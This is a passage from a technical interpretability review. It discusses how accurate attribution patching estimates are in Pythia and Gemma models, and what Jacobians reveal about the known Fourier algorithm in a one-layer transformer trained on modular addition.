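| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

One large corrected step made the Pythia estimates worse, and the estimates for factual recall barely improved. With enough steps, the sum should converge to the actual effect. The remaining error on factual recall therefore suggests that the gradient changes abruptly between steps, or that the estimate and the intervention differ in some other way.

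A large second-order term also warns that the first-order estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang flag an estimate when the second-order term is more than 0.3 times its size. In Pythia 410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. For the saturated copying head, the ratio is 10, so the estimate is flagged even though the second-order correction recovers only 1% of the effect.

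Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in attribution patching estimates often have the same sign within a prompt. They measure a small sample of components exactly, shift all the other estimates by the median error, and use the rest of their exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same number of measurements only on the largest estimates. An analyst with hundreds of Jacobian directions could similarly test a varied sample as well as the top few, and check whether the errors share a pattern.

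### A block whose algorithm is known

The best test of what Jacobians reveal is a model whose mechanism is already known. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model represents each number as angles at five frequencies and adds the angles, which is equivalent to multiplying complex numbers of length one. Replacing parts of the network with this formula did not harm its performance.

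Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) computed derivatives in this model in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*. For each frequency, they varied the first number's stream in the two relevant directions, passed it through attention and the MLP, and measured the MLP's contribution to the output in two matching directions. The result is a 2×2 section of a cross-token Jacobian, excluding attention's direct contribution to the output.

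If the network multiplied complex numbers exactly, this matrix would only rotate and rescale, so its two singular values would be equal. In the trained network, the larger was typically 1.9 to 2.6 times the smaller. The matrix also reversed orientation, as a mirror does, at 1% to 21% of the points tested, depending on the frequency. Yet the model answered all 12,769 possible sums correctly. Training tests only 113 values of each number, so it puts little pressure on the slopes between them to match the formula.

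The derivatives did contain a trace of the algorithm. On a distortion scale where 0 means the matrix only rotates and rescales the plane, and 1 means it flattens the plane to a line, the five frequencies had medians of 0.30 to 0.44. Twenty random planes had a typical value of 0.70, though three of them fell within or near the frequencies' range. Differences in how the planes' coordinates were set up may explain part of the gap.

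Low distortion was a poor indicator that the model had learned the algorithm. Most of the fall in distortion came early in training, when the measure of the circuit's formation was only about 3% of its later value. At a later checkpoint, halfway to good performance on new sums, distortion at an input was almost unrelated to how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, with correlations no larger than 0.026 in absolute value.

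The exact formula makes the ideal Jacobian for the first number a rotation by the second number's angle when the second number is fixed. One such matrix looks like an arbitrary rotation, and the average over all 113 second numbers is zero. To detect the addition, an analyst would have to track how the rotation changes with the second number.
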